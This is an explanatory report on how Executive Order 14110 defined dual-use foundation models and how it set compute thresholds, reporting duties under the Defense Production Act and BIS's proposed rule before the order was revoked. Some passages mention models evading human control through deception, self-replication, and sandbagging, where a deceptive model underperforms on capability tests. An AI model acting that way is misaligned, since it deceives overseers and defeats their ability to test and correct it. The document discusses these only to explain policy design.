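# What happened to the US category of dual-use foundation models after Executive Order 14110 was revoked

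## How the 2023 order defined a dual-use foundation model

A dual-use foundation model is a broadly capable AI model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as designing weapons or attacking computer networks. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. President Joe Biden made these models a category of US federal policy on 30 October 2023 by signing Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". The order required companies developing them to report to the government on their training plans, security and tests for dangerous abilities. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

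The federal government remained interested in powerful models after the 2023 order was revoked. Export and investment rules, voluntary testing and a new executive order of June 2026 all single out some models for special treatment. Whether any of them kept a class of models defined by capability depends on what puts a model in the class, who decides, what duty follows and what legal force the instrument has. The 2023 order is the baseline for that comparison. It defined dual-use foundation models by what they could do, but its reporting requirement depended on how much computation was used to train them.

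### Foundation models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) defines a foundation model as a general model of language, images, speech or other data that can support many AI tasks. Developers used to train a separate system for each task, such as translation or spam filtering. With a foundation model, they train one large model and then adapt it.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one (Llama 3's tokens average just under four characters of English). After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Most parameters are weights, and policy documents use the two terms almost interchangeably. In post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions,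 suit human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It is a good example for applying the 2023 order's definition because Meta published both numbers.

### What an executive order can require of a company

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Good Authority's *Good to know: executive orders and their cousins* stresses that such orders govern the work of federal employees directly and the conduct of private citizens only indirectly. A president can use one to direct the Secretary of Commerce, but needs another source of authority to bind a company.

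Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, explains that a president's power to issue an executive order can come from the Constitution or from a delegation by Congress. In the leading case, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither source supported it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out the test courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

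Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that surveys the defense industrial base, explained this authority in a proposed reporting rule published in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). An earlier executive order had passed the president's power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it to BIS. So section 4.2 of Biden's order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports from companies.

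This legal basis shaped what the order could require. Developers had to inform the government, but they did not need a federal licence to train or release a model. A power to collect information would have been a weak legal basis for a licensing requirement.

Defining the category in an executive order also made it easy to revoke. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes statutory definitions from regulatory ones, which usually appear in an agency's regulations and occasionally in an executive order. Congress has to pass another statute to change a statutory definition, but a president can revoke a definition in an executive order unless Congress has adopted it. As Richards recounts, Congress has sometimes done so: the Supreme Court held that the Alaska Statehood Act had ratified the terms of a naval oil reserve that President Harding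 created by order in 1923.

### The definition in section 3(k)

Section 3(k) of the order set five conditions, and a model had to meet all of them (Federal Register, 2023). The first four concerned how developers built the model and how widely it applied, while the last concerned danger.

To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on "broad" data, but the order gave no measure of breadth. Llama 3's pre-training data is an example of broad data. Roughly half of the tokens covered general knowledge, a quarter covered mathematics and reasoning, 17% were computer code, and 8% were text in many languages. A model trained only on chest X-rays would not meet this condition.

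The definition also required that the model "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervised training, a model learns from data that nobody has labeled by hand, for example by predicting the next word of a sentence and comparing its prediction with the actual word. Almost every commercial model also goes through a post-training stage in which people write or rate example answers. Without the word "generally", a developer might have argued that this stage took the model outside the definition.

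The definition also required a model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters". This is the only quantity in the definition, and it is imprecise because "tens of billions" could start at ten billion or at twenty. Llama 3.1 came in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The smallest fell outside the definition regardless of its capabilities, and the other two met the size requirement.

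The model also had to be applicable "across a wide range of contexts". This overlaps with the requirement that it be trained on broad data, but a developer could train a model on a great variety of text and then deliver something that only sorts customer complaints.

The condition about danger covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security, public health or safety, or some combination of these. The definition therefore included models that did not perform this well at release but could easily be modified to do so. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and continue the training.

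Three examples follow, and the phrase "such as by" marks them as illustrations and not as a closed list.

- The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts who want to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The comparison is with what the same people could manage without the model, so help that only a trained virologist could use would not obviously count.
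- The model enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automating both the discovery of software flaws and their exploitation, against many kinds of target. A tool that finds flaws in one company's product would fall short of this.
- The model permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The first two examples describe people misusing a tool. This one can also describe a model that itself escapes supervision, and the wording leaves open who does the evading.

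Under the last sentence of the definition, in section 3(k), a model still counted as a dual-use foundation model if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards meant to keep users from its unsafe capabilities. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add a filter, such as Llama Guard, which Meta released alongside Llama 3. Neither measure would have changed a model's classification, which depended on its underlying capabilities. That is sensible if safeguards can fail or if someone with the weights can remove them.

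Section 3(k) defined dual-use foundation models broadly, by their capabilities, but named no test or score for deciding which models qualified. A capability threshold would need to specify the level of tested performance at which a model enters the class. The section also did not define "high levels of performance", "serious risk" or "easily", and section 4.2 did not assign any official to test models and declare them dual-use.

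### How to count training compute

The order based the reporting duty on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a company could check that figure for itself. The total included both floating-point operations (FLOP), which work on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation, and integer operations, which work on whole numbers.

Developers normally estimate this total from the size of the model and the amount of data. For a dense model, one in which every parameter helps to process every token, the rule of thumb is:

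training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from two passes through the network. On the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. On the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula for large dense language models in its guidelines on general-purpose AI. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

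The formula needs adjusting for some newer models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the parameters active for each token. But the size condition in section 3(k) depended on the number of parameters a model "contains", which most naturally means all of them.

A developer can also calculate the total number of operations from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips actually reach. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia's H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. Each chip had a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and reached half of it, so the total was about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

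These totals depend heavily on counting conventions. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step. BIS proposed in the Federal Register to count that step as two operations, which is the convention behind the factor of six. Counting it as one would halve every total, so a developer could use twice the compute before reaching the same threshold. BIS also proposed to count both pre-training and fine-tuning as part of training. Biden's order had no rules comparable to the more detailed European guidelines, which require developers to include the compute for generating private synthetic data, even discarded samples, but let them leave out red-teaming and failed experiments and allow their estimates to be off by 30%.

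### The interim thresholds in section 4.2(b)

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that would make models and computing clusters subject to the reporting requirement. The secretary first had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the conditions were defined, the interim figures in the Federal Register text applied. BIS's September 2024 proposal would have kept most of those figures.

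| Subject of the report | Interim condition in the order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same figure, in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Machines in a single datacenter, links above 100 Gbit/s, theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second | Links above 300 Gbit/s, theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, no single-datacenter condition |

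The threshold of 10^26 operations is over 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. It is 40 times the 2.5 × 10^24 that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

The order's networking condition for clusters required machines to be "transitively connected", meaning that each could reach every other, directly or through other machines or switches. A large training run splits one model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so fast links distinguish a cluster that can train a large model from a building full of separate computers.

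None of these conditions involves weapons, cyberattack or evasion of control. A model could meet the full definition in section 3(k) and still fall outside the interim reporting duty because its developer had used 5 × 10^25 operations to train it. Section 4.2(b) also applied to "any model" above the threshold, without requiring a finding that it was dangerous. The lower threshold for biological models could cover models too small to meet the definition. For example, one language model in the European Commission's examples has 600 million parameters, and training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 operations. A model of the same size trained on as many tokens of protein sequences would have crossed the biological threshold with far fewer parameters than section 3(k) required.

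BIS's proposed rule did not fully settle whether a model had to meet both the definition and the technical conditions before a company had to report it. The introduction said the reporting requirements were meant for dual-use foundation models that also met the technical conditions. The operative text in the Federal Register would have required a company to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations. BIS would then have asked the company questions about dual-use foundation models.

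Elsewhere, the order used computing power in place of any test of what a model could do. Section 4.2(c) told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Until the secretary defined those models, a model counted as having that potential if its training took more than the same 10^26 operations, on a cluster that met the same speed and networking conditions, according to the copy of the order in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

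Compute thresholds were practical because the reporting duty covered planned training as well as finished models. Section 4.2(a) applied to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. Before a run begins, a company knows roughly how much compute it intends to use, but it cannot test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The thresholds were set with future models in mind. In September 2024, more than ten months after the order, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and it estimated that between zero and fifteen companies were above the model or cluster thresholds.

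### Two worked examples

Llama 3.1 405B shows how high the model threshold was. Its training compute comes to:

6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta reports the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. That is 38% of 10^26, so one of the largest open-weight models of 2024 fell well below the reporting threshold. Even if the true total were 30% higher, it would still be under 5 × 10^25. To reach the threshold, Meta would have had to use another 6.2 × 10^25 operations in post-training, more than one and a half times the pre-training total, or train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens.

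The cluster threshold converts into time. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations after:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That assumes every chip always calculates at full speed, which never happens. Chips wait for results from other chips, and hardware breaks. Meta's engineers counted 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. Across the main configurations of the Llama run, the chips reached 38% to 43% of their theoretical peak speed. At that rate, the same cluster would need 27 to 30 days.

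A cluster of this size was very large for its time. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their peak of 989 trillion each. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s in a cluster of about 24,000, with links of 400 Gbit/s. The links met the order's networking condition, but the whole cluster had only about a quarter of the required speed, so it was too small to report. It could still have trained a reportable model. With 16,384 chips each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, as they did for much of the Llama run, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 177 days.

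## Whether training compute identifies dangerous models

Training compute is a convenient basis for a reporting duty, but a compute threshold identifies dangerous models only if danger rises with compute. In 2024, while the order was in force, researchers disagreed about whether it does. The models of 2025 and 2026 provide a better test than researchers had then.

### The case for compute thresholds

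Compute became a stand-in for danger because of scaling laws, the empirical relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss usually improves performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that each of these relationships is imprecise. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" but defend its use, mostly on practical grounds.

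Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so a regulator can ask for better security before there are any weights to steal. A compute threshold is also hard to evade. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold, using the same methods, gets a weaker model, whereas it might get under a benchmark threshold by lowering its score without giving up much real ability. A compute threshold also leaves out most start-ups and universities because they can't afford such large runs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

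They proposed compute only as an initial filter. A company whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. They thought the 2023 order came close to this because it demanded information but did not prescribe safeguards. If such a rule flagged a harmless model, the company would have to do some unnecessary paperwork. A more sceptical newsletter article, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, still describes the order's approach as a "plausible first draft" for getting the leading companies to talk to the government, but a poor basis for anything more burdensome.

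### The case against

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the main critique in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that no government had justified its choice of threshold. Much of her evidence is that small models have overtaken large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best score for a model of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters.

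These comparisons are weaker evidence about training compute than they appear, because they are based on model size. A small model trained on more text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. But the causes Hooker identifies, such as cleaner data and better training methods, also let developers train more capable models with the same compute.

A model's training compute total can omit some of the compute that contributed to its capabilities. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student's total need not include the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho.

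Developers can also use more compute at inference, when the model answers questions, by having it write out a long chain of reasoning or produce many answers and keep the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the order's threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower as a margin of safety.

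Adding inference compute to the total would not solve the problem, because the amount depends on how each customer runs the model, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. The same paper notes that extra inference has limits, since a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute.

The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. It covered xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that exceeded the threshold sixfold, although Hooker found no sign that it was riskier than its predecessors. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model with some ability to model biological sequences, probably fell outside the lower threshold because biology was not the main part of its training data. A developer could deliberately avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler were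 themselves unsure that a biological threshold made sense. Specialized biological tools need roughly one-hundredth as much compute as general models, so many more laboratories can build them, and their abilities depend more on the quality of the data.

Both sides regard compute as a crude measure and want to use others alongside it, but they disagree about whether a crude filter is good enough as a first step. Testing models above the threshold can identify the harmless ones, but it can't catch dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. The filter's usefulness therefore depends on how few dangerous models fall below the threshold, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is unfavorable on that point.

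### How many models exceed the thresholds now

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations in a list that runs to about mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that threshold. When developers had published enough information, its researchers calculated compute from the number of parameters and amount of training data, or from the chips used and training time. Otherwise, they often inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tested it on models with known compute.

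Only two models on that list have a numerical estimate above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but it is speculative, and its plausible range starts well below the threshold. A later Epoch AI table adds Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, but has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outsiders cannot confidently count the models above 10^26 unless developers disclose their compute, as the order's reporting duty would have required.

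The best available estimate comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The researchers extrapolated spending, chip performance and the length of training runs to estimate the largest run each year, then divided compute among other models according to the historical pattern. They counted notable, publicly known models from around the world and treated all versions built on one training run as a single model. So the 2023 threshold, which covered virtually no models in September 2024, would probably cover a few dozen as of December 2026, or fewer if the duty applied only to US companies.

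The number of models above the threshold will keep growing if the threshold stays fixed. The same projection gives over 200 models by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and 165 with more than 10^25, by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold also protects small developers less over time, because the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

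### How well compute predicts capability

Within one family of models, training compute is a good guide to ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. It measured ability by time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute.

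The relationship between training compute and capability is much weaker across models from different developers and dates. The table pairs Epoch AI's compute estimates with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Version released | Estimated training compute | Capability score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 (145–154) |
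| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 (147–156) |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 (127–133) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 (139–147) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 (147–157) |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 (135–147) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 147 (144–153) |

Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet their scores are too close to tell apart. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover only Grok 4, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fall below even the European Union's threshold of 10^25. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used similar compute, but their scores differ by about 13 points, a gap outside both intervals.

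The compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-4o are rough, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to close a fiftyfold gap. A more serious limitation is that the index measures general ability, which is only indirect evidence of skill at weapons design or cyberattack. Two models with equal scores may differ considerably in either skill.

New models do not always use more training compute than old ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 was a counterexample, although the analysts expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline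 in compute.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but nobody knows the rate with much precision. The published estimates that Ho collected for Epoch AI range from a factor of 1.1 to 300 per year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

One common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a version of this method and finds a median fall of about tenfold a year, but it has few data points and describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses other capability scores and subjective weights, and estimates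 a 60-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a more cautious range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study.

The consequences differ enormously over the three years since the order. Take an ability that would have required 10^26 operations in late 2023:

- At twofold a year, it would require about 1.3 × 10^25 in late 2026.
- At tenfold, it would require 10^23.
- At fiftyfold, it would require 8 × 10^20.

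Even at the slowest of these rates, the 2023 threshold is eight times too high for the ability it originally corresponded to. The faster rates may exaggerate what a small developer can do, however. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Ho discusses, suggest that some improvements help mainly at large scale. Replacing an older type of network with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, part of the measured progress is available only to companies that already train large models. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, far fewer than any model that matters for policy uses.

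A regulator updating the threshold has reason to lower it as training becomes more efficient, but also to raise it as the number of covered models grows. Hooker would set it automatically at a percentile of each year's models. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a model could then fall outside the class despite having the same dangerous ability as models covered the year before. Lowering the threshold also has a limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training runs could eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, at which point compute-based rules would probably stop working.

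### What a capability threshold needs

A capability threshold avoids these problems by measuring what a model can do, but it needs a valid test. One criterion in the 2023 definition, for example, was whether a model substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts seeking biological weapons. A multiple-choice biology exam would not measure that, but a trial comparing novices with and without the model would come closer. A general score can't replace such tests, because the model with the highest overall score may not be the best at a particular task. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score of any model, 166, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, 167 to 164. Someone also has to decide what score counts as dangerous.

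Testers then need enough access to bring out the model's full ability. If a model refuses dangerous requests, they may need a version not trained to refuse, as well as the tools and inference compute that a determined attacker would have. Under a definition like section 3(k), which included models that someone could easily modify, they would also have to try fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that regulators had the expertise to run or check such tests.

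A low score may also be misleading. A company could choose favorable tests or train its model to do badly on them, and a deceptive model could underperform on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Independent testers and fine-tuning make low scores harder to fake. Keeping the test secret also helps, as with the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, but outsiders then cannot judge the test's quality. A high score shows that the model has an ability, but even with these measures a low score cannot prove that it doesn't.

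The rule also has to specify when to test. Testing just before release is too late to protect the weights during training or to prevent harm from use inside the company. A single test soon becomes outdated if the developer keeps improving the model. Heim and Koessler recommend repeating tests periodically and for each new model family, since testing every minor variant would be impractical.

Even a well-designed capability threshold misses abilities that nobody thought to test for and models that nobody tested. Training compute can help find some of those untested models, but a low-compute model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has to be added to the class some other way. Under the EU AI Act, as Heim and Koessler explain, the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. Biden's order had no such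 procedure.

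## The reporting and red-team duties, and how they ended

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their test results, but not to run any particular test or fix the problems they found. The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make reporting compulsory.

### The power to demand information

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to mobilize industry for war. The original act let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, and settle labor disputes, but Congress allowed those powers to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that three of the act's seven titles remain. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III pays for extra production through loans, purchases and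 subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

BIS relied on the information-gathering power in section 705, in Title VII of the act. Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from anyone, if that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. BIS's September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register also quotes the act's definition of national defense, which includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity".

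Section 705 had practical advantages for an administration that wanted reports quickly. It required no new legislation, and BIS already had an approved procedure for surveying defense suppliers under it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use its existing number for the AI reports. The DPA also forbids the government to publish the answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. Companies had good reason to want that protection because they would be describing unreleased models and the security around them.

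### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order covered companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showing an intent to develop one. The text in the Federal Register required them to report, on an ongoing basis, on:

- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with it;
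- who owned and who held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- how the finished model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives, such as changes that improved the results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether the model could find software flaws and write exploits for them, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, replicate or spread itself, or make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use.

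The interim duty was limited to the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted," so how much a company had to disclose depended on how much it had tested, and a company that had done no testing had no results to send. The order therefore gave the government access to developers' own evidence about dangerous abilities but did not guarantee that such evidence existed.

The four subjects on the interim list also differed from the dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the list covered only biological ones. The list also replaced evasion of human control through deception with self-replication, which is narrower and easier to test. If a model met the definition because it was good at designing chemical weapons, the interim list would not have required its developer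 to report tests of that ability.

Under a separate duty, any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied whether or not they trained models, so a company that only rented out its chips had to report the cluster but had no red-team results to submit. A developer with its own cluster had to file both kinds of report.

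### The survey of January 2024

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose these requirements. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. At this stage, BIS officials could require a company to answer even if it had not registered itself or failed a test.

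In its later proposal, BIS mentions the survey but does not name the companies that received it or say how many there were. The DPA protects the answers from disclosure, so the public cannot tell how much red-team evidence the survey produced or whether officials acted on it.

A survey sent to chosen companies could miss developers BIS had not heard of, and the answers would soon be out of date. BIS therefore proposed a standing rule requiring companies to identify themselves every quarter.

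### How the proposed rule would have worked

BIS published the proposal on 11 September 2024. It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company covered universities and research centers.

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a US developer had planned a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations from September to December. The developer would have gone through these steps:

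1. By 15 April, it emails BIS to give notice of the run. The notice has to cover everything planned for the next six months, up to 15 October.
2. BIS sends questions about the developer's models, security, weights and red-team results. The proposal sets no deadline for BIS to do this.
3. The developer answers within 30 calendar days of receiving the questions.
4. If BIS finds the answer incomplete, the developer has 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 if it is still incomplete. If BIS only wants something clarified, the developer has seven days but can ask for more.
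5. The developer gives notice again on 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, because the run is still planned, under way or recently finished.
6. If it then has no other run or cluster to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters. Its last confirmation is due on 15 October 2027, almost two years after the run ended.

Companies that had fully answered the January survey would not have had to repeat themselves. They would have reported only additions and changes.

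The six-month look-ahead was meant to give the government notice of a large run before it began, but developers reported only every three months. A developer that settled its plans on 16 April did not have to report them until 15 July. A cluster just large enough to be reportable, running as efficiently as Meta's did for Llama 3.1, would take about a month to reach 10^26 operations. A company could therefore start and finish a reportable run between two notices. Most developers plan such expensive runs much further ahead, so this gap would probably have mattered only for a company trying to delay its report.

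BIS's questions would have gone slightly beyond the order, which lists only training, weights and red-teaming. The proposal adds a fourth subject, "other information" about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models or about risks to national security, though BIS attributed this item to section 4.2(a) of the order. The addition would have let BIS ask about abilities that nobody had foreseen in 2023, such as a new kind of cyberattack, but it would also have made the duty less predictable for companies.

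BIS's proposal narrowed the definition of a large cluster by raising the minimum link speed, which would have excluded some clusters that the order covered. It also widened the definition by dropping the single-datacenter condition, so a developer could not have avoided the duty by spreading one fast network across several buildings. The proposal specified that peak speed meant speed "without sparsity", so the second, higher figure that chipmakers often advertise for calculations that skip zeros would not have counted.

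BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. According to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the bureau most wanted advice on whether quarterly notices were frequent enough, how to collect and store such sensitive information, and whether to change the technical thresholds. BIS had not made the rule final when President Biden left office just over three months later, and the quarterly duty never took effect.

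### Whether the act covered AI safety

The main legal objection to the reporting duty is that it stretched the Defense Production Act, a wartime production statute, beyond its purpose. Critics objected to broad uses of the act before the AI order and still do after its revocation. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress made a similar complaint when the Biden administration used Title III of the act to expand clean energy production.

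Grabow is arguing against subsidies for favored industries, which section 705 doesn't provide. But the complaint about the definition of national defense applies to AI reporting too. Most of the order's questions concerned the safety of commercial products, and a law about military supply is an odd basis for asking them.

BIS answered this objection in its proposal by linking each kind of information to the defense industry. Manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more maneuverable, improve signals intelligence equipment and detect cyberattacks faster. BIS argued that if manufacturers were going to build dual-use foundation models into such products, the government had to know whether US companies were developing enough suitable models. It also had to know whether the models were reliable, since an accident with military equipment can kill people, and whether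 an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, it had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries using such models, for example to develop weapons.

Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, told contractors that the government might learn from the survey which models were secure enough for defense work and which gaps it might pay to fill.

The argument is convincing for some of the questions. A defense ministry that plans to depend on a model clearly has reason to care who holds the weights and how well they are protected. The argument is less convincing for the red-team subjects. Whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen has little to do with the supply of military equipment, and BIS connected the two only by saying that the results would show whether the defense industry needed more investment or better safeguards. The statute supports a more direct argument, because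 its definition of national defense includes homeland security, which would cover an attack by a terrorist group without relying on procurement.

The scheme's permanence is harder to defend. Section 705 expressly allows studies of what industry can do for national defense, and a study normally ends. BIS wrote that dual-use foundation models would probably bring major advances to industries on which national defense depends, and that these advances required "an ongoing assessment" of the AI industry. An ongoing assessment may be good policy, but it would have turned a power to study an industry into something close to routine supervision of it.

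### Reports on foreign customers of US cloud companies

BIS's proposed rule would not have covered a foreign developer working abroad, even one that trained its model on rented American chips. Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order instead required the cloud company renting out the chips to report that customer.

The order relied for this on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Executive Order 13694 had declared such an emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015. The Commerce Department proposed regulations in January 2024.

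A cloud company's report had to at least identify the foreign customer and disclose that the training run existed. It did not have to include red-team results, which a cloud company would not normally have. Because a customer could otherwise avoid a report by buying through an intermediary, the order also required US cloud companies to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers passed on the same information.

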